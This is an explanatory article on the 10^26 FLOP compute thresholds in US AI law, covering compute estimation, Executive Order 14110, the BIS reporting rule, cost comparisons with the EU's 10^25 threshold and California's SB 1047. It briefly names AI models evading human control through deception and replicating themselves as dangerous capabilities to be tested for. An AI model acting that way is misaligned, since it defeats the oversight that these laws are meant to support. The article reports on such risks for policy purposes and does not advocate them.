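# The 10^26 FLOP thresholds in US AI law, and how frontier training runs overtook them

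## What a training-compute threshold is and how training compute is estimated

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. A developer that uses more than that amount to train an AI model takes on legal duties, such as telling a government about the model or testing it for dangerous abilities. The best-known US threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced it, and California, other states and the drafters of federal bills later adopted it. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable threshold of 10^25 operations.

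An AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, works out how wrong the output was, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Training compute is the total number of operations in this process. These are mostly floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also counts integer operations, since chips may not always do this work in floating point.

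The 10^26 thresholds apply to this total, which is easy to confuse with a computer's speed. Speed is measured in operations per second, abbreviated as FLOP/s or FLOPS with a capital S. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, chip speed is the speedometer reading.

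The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15, in the 16-bit format often used for training, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand would need just under four months.

Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, and a factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore one order of magnitude below the American threshold of 10^26, or a tenth of the compute. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three.

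### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method counts operations from the design of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (10^12) trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13), the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above the US threshold of 10^26.

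Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the six comes from. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute.) When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The computer then works backward through the layers to find out how to change the parameters. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how much of the error to pass to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

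This rule of thumb needs adjusting in some cases. If the developer trains on the same data twice, the total compute doubles. Many recent models also have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so the estimate should use the number of active parameters instead of the published total. If a tenth of the invented model's parameters were active at a time, its training compute would drop to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

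The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose the developer of the invented model trained it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on 30,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, was 40%, the training compute was 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. This is about 14% below the first estimate, a fairly normal difference between the two methods. For Llama 2 70B, a well-documented model that Meta released in 2023, Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from the parameters and tokens.

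Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty in the hardware method. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its database, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. For the invented model, 30% would mean 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 50% would mean 1.3 × 10^26. So an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and dates still could not tell whether this model exceeded 10^26 FLOP. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has enough information.

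The estimate also depends on the number format, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Among the hardware in research papers from 2021, Epoch AI found that the average peak speed was more than five times as high for 16-bit numbers as for 32-bit ones, so guessing the wrong format can throw off an estimate by that factor. Counting methods differ too. Some software counts a combined multiply-and-add as one operation, while Epoch AI follows the chipmakers and counts two.

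### Which computation counts

Both formulas describe a single large run, but developers train a model in several stages. They first pre-train it on a very large and broad collection of data. They then fine-tune it on narrower material and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers may also use other models to generate synthetic training data, and they do test runs that they discard.

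There is no agreed standard for which of these count toward the total. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The European rules also include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Heim and Koessler would leave out the later stages because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and someone would have to measure the compute again each time. They also point out that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was 14%.

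That second argument is weaker now because it dates from 2024, before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so excluding them is a decision about what the threshold is for.

### What developers disclose, and how far off the estimates are

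A developer can calculate its total training compute closely from the logs of its own chips. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models describes the same two methods. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the permitted error as 30%.

Outsiders have much less information. According to its documentation, Epoch AI's database gives training compute for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%), the number of chips for 23% and utilisation for 2%. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked researchers to state their compute routinely, which suggests that they were not already doing so.

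The gaps are worst among the largest models, the ones a threshold is meant to catch. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of the speculative ones it gave no number, and judged that the model had passed 10^25 FLOP from its performance and its developer's computing resources. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out that they had passed it.

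When a developer publishes neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), it fits a curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses each curve to find the compute that would normally correspond to the undisclosed model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For one model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

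Those error figures are probably too low for secretive developers' models, since the test could only use documented models. The method also tends to overstate how much compute newer models needed, because its curve is fitted to older models, which score worse for the same compute. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models because they spend extra compute while answering, which breaks the usual link between score and training compute.

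Epoch AI gives every record in its database one of three labels, each representing a 90% confidence interval. These intervals are wider than might be expected from the benchmark method's average error. The last column applies them to a hypothetical estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Label | Error band | When it applies | Range around 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 either way | figures reported, or only utilisation guessed | 6.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 |
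| Likely | factor of 10 | some details ambiguous, such as the number format | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | hardware and training time largely guesswork | 6.5 × 10^24 to 6.2 × 10^27 |

Even with the best label, "Confident", an outside estimate of twice the American threshold leaves some chance that the model was below it. The whole "Confident" band is above the threshold only when the estimate exceeds 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

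### Why lawmakers chose compute anyway

Lawmakers would like to measure how much harm a model could do, or at least how capable it is, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Training compute can be estimated before the run begins, because the developer has already chosen the number of parameters and the amount of data that go into the first formula. Heim and Koessler emphasize this advantage. They accept that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better, but argue that these come too late and take too much work to serve as a first filter.

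Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and an outside party, such as a cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, universities and small companies could not afford to reach a high threshold, so they don't need a special exemption.

Compute thresholds matter because training compute is related to capability. The evidence for this comes from "scaling laws", measured relationships in which a model's prediction error falls steadily as training compute grows. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites models OpenAI trained while developing GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved abruptly. Still, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, published in 2024, attributes about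 two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale, and rates compute as the best available predictor of broad capabilities.

However, the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on two benchmarks rose with compute, but also that recent models beat older ones trained with the same amount. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, a trend called algorithmic efficiency, so a fixed number of operations represents more capability each year. Supporters of thresholds knew this when they proposed them. Heim and Koessler want compute to decide only which models deserve a closer look. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect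 proxy" and uses it because nothing more suitable is available at present. Others thought it too poor a proxy to legislate on, and the dispute peaked in 2024 over a California bill.

### Thresholds, caps and headroom

A threshold, as the term is used here, places duties on a developer without prohibiting the training run. Under the European rules, for example, a developer whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer then has further duties but may continue training. A cap, by contrast, makes it illegal for a training run to exceed a given level of compute. Every American law or order that used 10^26 FLOP used it as a threshold. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore broke none of them merely by being that large, and the fact that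 one developer after another passed the threshold did not in itself mean the law had failed.

All these thresholds are also fixed numbers, which stay the same as training runs grow. A relative threshold would rise with them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes one version, in which a regulator would identify the largest model to date and, for the next three months, place extra reporting duties on any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25. If someone then trained a model with 5 × 10^26, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^25 at the next review. Such a rule would keep covering the largest training runs of the day, but it requires a reliable compute figure for the largest run in the world, and the developers most likely to hold that record often do not publish one. With a fixed threshold,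 a company can tell years ahead whether its plans will bring it under the law.

Headroom is the gap between a threshold and the largest known training run. It can be a ratio (how many times larger a run would have to be to reach the threshold) or a length of time (how long until some run passes it). Only a fixed threshold above the frontier has headroom that can shrink, since a relative threshold of the kind just described starts out below the largest run. The compute of the largest known run is usually an estimate, so any figure for headroom is subject to the error bands in the table. It also leaves out any runs that developers have kept secret.

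## October 2023: the executive order sets a reporting line at 10^26

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order covers AI across most of the federal government's work, from privacy to hiring, and sets the 10^26 threshold in section 4.2, on the safety of the most powerful models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold, but two companies had already raised the idea in May 2023. OpenAI had suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft had written that a compute threshold might be the best option then available for deciding which models to regulate.

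The order did not fix the number for good. Section 4.2(b), as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data (such as the sequences of DNA or proteins) with more than 10^23 operations;
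- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second for AI training, and with network links of over 100 gigabits a second between its machines.

The threshold for biological models is a thousandth of the general one. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a plausible one is that a specialised model could become dangerous in its own field with far less compute than a general model would need.

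The cluster threshold is a speed, while the other two are total amounts of computation. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 in about 12 days, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% utilisation. The order did not specify the number format for this speed. Reaching it would take roughly 100,000 H100 chips with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. A developer could train a reportable model on a much smaller cluster. The 30,000 chips in the earlier worked example pass 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, although their combined peak speed is less than a third of the cluster threshold.

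Press and legal summaries have confused these conditions. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 news report, gives the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the speed of a reportable cluster. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, states that the 10^26 threshold applied only to models trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. That is true of section 4.2(c), which told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. For the time being, such a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster that met the speed and network conditions. Under section 4.2(b), the size of the cluster did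 not affect whether a company had to report a model.

### What companies had to report

The duty fell on companies working on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts), with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting these capabilities.

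This definition depends on what a model can do, so a company can't apply it with any confidence before training, and applying it afterwards is still difficult. According to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, TIME). The compute numbers were a stand-in until the Commerce Department came up with something better.

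Section 4.2(b) refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which sounds as if only finished models counted. But section 4.2(a), which contains the duty itself, applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" these models, and required them to report on an ongoing basis. They had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
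- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, a company had to include the results of any tests it had run in four areas: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's potential to replicate itself. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

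These were all duties to give information. According to TIME, even for models above the threshold, the order explicitly required companies only to tell the government the results of their red-team tests. A company had to report alarming results, but section 4.2 set no pass mark and did not require government approval for training or release.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handled the reports, relied on a provision that allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what the country's industry can produce. This power suits a reporting threshold, but it would not by itself have supported a cap on training compute.

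BIS had to connect AI models to defence production. Makers of military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and BIS expected more capable models to improve these products further. In its view, the government therefore needed to know whether American companies were developing enough suitable models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also needed to know about the models' dangerous abilities so that it could prepare for adversaries who used them to develop weapons.

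The order's reporting requirements relied on a broad reading of the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that courts could strike down this use of the Act and that the next administration might overturn the requirements. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

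### The first reports and the proposed rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The answers are confidential, and the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. BIS later confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but did not say how many companies had answered or whether any had reported a run above 10^26 FLOP.

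A single survey could not provide reports "on an ongoing basis", so BIS proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and gave the public until 11 October to comment. Each quarter, a company would have to notify BIS by email if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its first notification, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

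Six months is fairly long notice for a training run, which may take only three or four months, so the government would often have learned of a model before training began.

BIS kept the general threshold at 10^26 but proposed changes to the other conditions.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | more than 10^26 operations | unchanged |
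| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | same number, but in a separate survey |
| Clusters: speed | 10^20 operations a second | more than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Clusters: network links | over 100 gigabits a second | over 300 gigabits a second |
| Clusters: location | a single data centre | no such condition |

"Sparsity" is a chip feature that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the advertised speed. It is generally not useful for training, so leaving it out avoids counting a cluster as twice as fast as it is. The change to the location condition closed a possible gap. Harned had pointed out that researchers were learning to spread training over distant machines, which might let a developer train a frontier model without any one data centre meeting the cluster conditions.

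The proposal also partly defined which computation counts, which the order had not done. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and explicitly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It counted a combined multiply-and-add as two operations. But the reporting duty applied to a "training run" above 10^26, and BIS did not state whether a developer should add up separate stages. Suppose a company pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then used 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, but neither stage does alone. This ambiguity mattered little in 2024 because the later stages were usually small.

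BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. That range is wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. Confidentiality may explain some of it, but BIS didn't say. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

That is little paperwork for companies of this size. The government's handling of the reports was perhaps a greater concern. The Federation of American Scientists argued that BIS was neither assigned nor equipped to coordinate a response to the dangerous capabilities companies reported.

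### Where the threshold stood among the models of 2023

When Biden signed the order, the most capable publicly available model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a new model would need nearly five times as much to reach the threshold. In December 2023, about five weeks after the order, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which was estimated to have used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold.

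Neither company published its own figure, so both numbers are uncertain. If the GPT-4 estimate was right to within a factor of three, the true figure was at most 6.3 × 10^25, below the threshold. The same margin gives Gemini Ultra a range of 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so it may have exceeded the threshold. Henshall wrote without qualification that no model had yet been trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was the best reading of the evidence in November 2023, before Gemini Ultra was released.

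BIS was more cautious ten months later. It wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's public survey of large models. That statement covers only models in use. A company could already have been training a larger model, and KSL reported in 2024 that some companies had probably started to.

### Why 10^26

The order does not explain why it uses 10^26. The most direct public account is second-hand. Scharre, who attended a Biden administration briefing, told TIME that an official had said the threshold was meant to exclude current models but probably capture the next generation of state-of-the-art models. TIME did not name the official.

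According to KSL's report, the people who drafted these rules acknowledged that the number was an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the day from the more powerful generation to follow. BIS's statement that virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold is consistent with that aim, though BIS was describing the threshold's effect and not the reason for it. KSL's report also notes that the order treated the metric as temporary, which section 4.2(b) confirms.

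Commentators reached much the same conclusion by comparing the order with the models. Scientific American expected the requirement to apply to the next version of GPT. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives a reason to set a threshold just above the frontier. GPT-4 could not design biological weapons, but a successor might be able to. The most capable language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so dangerous abilities would probably appear first in a model larger than any before it. A threshold between GPT-4's compute and the compute expected for GPT-5 would pick out that model for testing. The argument is good, but Transformer offered it as an example of sensible policy, so it is not evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

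It is also unclear who first suggested 10^26. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, alleged in a letter to Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, that RAND had played an outsized role in drafting the order, particularly section 4. A RAND spokesperson had said that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Even if Cruz was right about RAND's influence, that would not show where the number came from.

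To meet the stated aim, the threshold had to be above 2.1 × 10^25, with some margin for error in the estimate, and low enough for the next generation to reach it. Several numbers would have worked, including 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and 10^26 may have been chosen because it was the only power of ten in that range. Nobody claimed on the record that a particular danger begins at 10^26 FLOP. *Cloud Wars* (Blue and Shankar, 2024) therefore had a point in calling the order's computing threshold arbitrary as an indicator of malicious activity. The threshold was less arbitrary as a way of separating existing models from future ones. Gemini Ultra is an awkward case because it was a new state-of-the-art model but, on the central estimate, reached only half the threshold.

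Scharre called computing power a "crude proxy" for the capabilities policymakers cared about. Another expert in the same TIME article warned that companies might aim for the same performance with slightly less compute, especially if reporting threatened their trade secrets. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told KSL in 2024 that the metric had emerged in good faith but was already starting to go out of date, because developers were doing more with smaller models. A company that stayed under the threshold by improving its methods would not have to report its model, however capable it was.

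### What the thresholds meant in money, and the European alternative

In March 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what a developer would have to spend to reach the American and European thresholds. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He assumed that the developer rented H100 chips at $2 an hour, trained in an 8-bit number format, in which the chip's peak speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and achieved 40% utilisation:

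operations per chip-hour = 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18

chip-hours for 10^26 operations = 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million

cost = 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69.4 million

Clark multiplied the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware problems, which brought the cost of a 10^26 run to about $104 million. A 10^25 run needs a tenth of the compute, so it would cost about $10.4 million. At the same rate, a run at the order's 10^23 threshold for biological models would cost only about $104,000, which a university laboratory could conceivably pay.

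These figures are rough, and the biggest assumption is the 8-bit format, which Clark justified by noting that some frontier developers had used it. In a 16-bit format the H100 is half as fast, so the cost of reaching 10^26 doubles to roughly $210 million. Clark also estimated the cost on the A100, Nvidia's previous generation of chip, at $119 million, assuming 80 cents an hour and 60% utilisation. The same allowance for problems raises that to about $178 million. None of the figures includes salaries, data or earlier experiments. The comparison between chips also shows that the cost of reaching a fixed threshold can fall as hardware improves, so more companies can afford to cross it without larger budgets.

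Far more companies would be affected at $10 million than at $100 million. Clark thought that very few US companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies around the world had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral, a French developer much smaller than OpenAI or Google, had done so with its Mistral Large model.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the US did. Article 51 of its AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 13 June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. According to the estimates, GPT-4 had already used about twice that much compute and Gemini Ultra about five times as much, so the European threshold was at the 2023 frontier or slightly behind it.

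The European duties were also heavier, even though the lower threshold applied them to more companies. A developer above 10^25 FLOP has to assess and mitigate risks, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity and provide information on energy consumption. Under the American order, a developer above 10^26 had to report what it was doing and what its tests had found. The two governments' aims help explain the difference. The EU wanted to regulate the most capable models already on sale, while the stated American aim was to leave those models alone and get early notice of their successors.

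Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, compared with a handful near that level in 2023. It is hard to judge whether European lawmakers had expected fewer without a forecast from them.

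## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the dispute over measuring risk by compute

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, about three months after Biden's executive order. The bill used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but imposed heavier duties on developers. They would have had to write a safety plan before training a large model, test the model before releasing it, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

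The California Legislature's version history for the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments between March and August. Both houses had passed the final text by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of the argument during those months was about whether counting training operations is a sensible way to decide which models are dangerous.

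### How the definition of a covered model changed

The bill's duties applied to "covered models". The first draft, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", if it was likely to perform about as well as such a model on the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models, or if it fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. The draft therefore covered capable models even if they were below the compute threshold.

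By the time of a hearing on 2 April, the performance test had become more precise. It now applied to any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for that hearing, explains that this was meant to keep powerful models within the bill as training became more efficient. If by 2026 a developer needed only half as much compute to get the same results, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have fallen under the bill.

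The weakness of this test was that nobody had released a model known to have used 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare its own model with a hypothetical one. Because the duties began before training, the developer would also have had to make this comparison before it had a model to benchmark. The committee found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to clarify the definition.

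The bill's 5 June text removed the comparison with a 2024 model and added a cost condition. A model now had to exceed 10^26 operations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer. The final bill specified prices at the start of training and adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026.

A model had to meet both conditions, so the one that was harder to meet determined the real threshold:

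effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

The cost condition could have exempted some runs above 10^26 operations from the start. At Clark's price of about $69.4 million for 10^26 operations, before his allowance for problems, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so a run of 1.2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. In the slower 16-bit format, 10^26 operations would have cost about $139 million, so any run above the compute threshold would also have met the cost condition.

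The June amendment therefore reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time. The performance test would have brought smaller training runs into the bill as methods improved, whereas the cost test would have let larger runs out as computing became cheaper. If prices had fallen to half of Clark's figure, a developer could have used almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) warned that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous, the legislature might have to change the cost condition. The bill let a state agency update the compute numbers from 2027, but not the dollar amounts.

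The rules on fine-tuning changed too. The first draft treated any modified copy of a model as a "derivative" and left the main duties with the original developer. The June text made an exception for copies fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original's training compute. Later that month, the Assembly committee proposed replacing this percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that used at least that much compute to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties for it.

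For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 25% equals the fixed number, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For an original trained with 10^27 FLOP, 25% would be 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed number. For larger models, the fixed number would therefore have shifted responsibility to the fine-tuning company after less fine-tuning. It was also easier to apply, because the company did not need to know the original's training compute.

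The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), added a second condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so this condition would have made no difference until prices fell by about half.

The $10 million condition left a gap, though, probably through a drafting mistake. The drafters put the same condition into the definition of a fine-tuned derivative, for which the original developer remained responsible. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. Typical fine-tuning of a model at the threshold would cost well under $10 million, so the gap included most fine-tuned copies.

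The effect of these changes is easiest to see with some invented models:

| Model | First draft | 5 June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, costing $150 million | covered | covered | covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, costing $80 million | covered | not covered | not covered |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but as capable as a 10^26 model of 2024 | covered | not covered | not covered |
| copy of a 10^27 FLOP model, fine-tuned with 5 × 10^25 FLOP for $35 million | derivative; original developer responsible | derivative; original developer responsible | new covered model; fine-tuning company responsible |

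The early drafts also let a developer avoid most of the duties if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, for example because the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer had to decide before training but could not test the model until afterward. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model if it first put the bill's safeguards in place.

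The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June. It agreed that assessing a model before it existed was confusing, and added that exemptions made little sense in a bill based on the idea that models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky. From then on, whether a developer had duties under the bill depended only on compute and cost, even if it could show that its model was harmless.

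### The duties, and the lack of any model to apply them to

The final text required a developer to secure a covered model against theft and tampering before training began, to be able to shut the model down, and to publish a safety and security protocol with sensitive parts removed. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

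These duties went well beyond the executive order, which only required developers to report information, but the bill did not cap compute. The early drafts barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained, and the final text restricted only use and release, again depending on the risk a model posed.

During the debate, nobody publicly identified a released model that met the test. Wiener told the Senate committee that the threshold exceeded the compute of any existing model, and that the largest were believed to have used only about 10^25 FLOP. The Assembly committee also put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. Estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were somewhat higher, but still below the threshold. Eric He's POLITICO article *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (2024) reported in March that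 the models the bill would cover did not exist, but that developers could produce them within a year.

Wiener justified the 10^26 threshold by extrapolating from existing models. He argued that performance rises with training compute, and that safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities in the models of the day but had found warning signs that much larger models might have them. He said it was therefore prudent to test models above 10^26 FLOP before releasing them.

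### The case against a compute threshold

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that the bill equated a model's size with its risk. Because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one, the coalition argued, the bill could burden developers of harmless models and fail to cover dangerous ones.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler accepted both halves of this objection, so they wanted to use compute only as a first filter. Tests of the model would then determine which precautions it needed. Heim and Koessler allowed some precautions based on compute alone, provided developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

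By this standard, SB 1047 was partly a filter, because a developer's assessment of the risk determined whether it could release a model. But a model's compute and cost determined whether the developer needed a shutdown capability and a written protocol, and after June the developer could not get these requirements lifted for a model that proved harmless.

The filter argument answers the charge that a threshold is too broad much better than the charge that it misses dangerous models. The developer of a large but harmless model has to do some testing and paperwork, and the tests show that the model is harmless. But a small, dangerous model never reaches the testing stage, so nobody finds the danger until later. Heim and Koessler replied that other laws should deal with small models, and that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. That is sensible,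 but it relies on lawmakers to pass those other laws.

SB 1047 also had no equivalent of the executive order's separate threshold for biological models. A biological model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have been at ten times that federal threshold but only 1% of California's.

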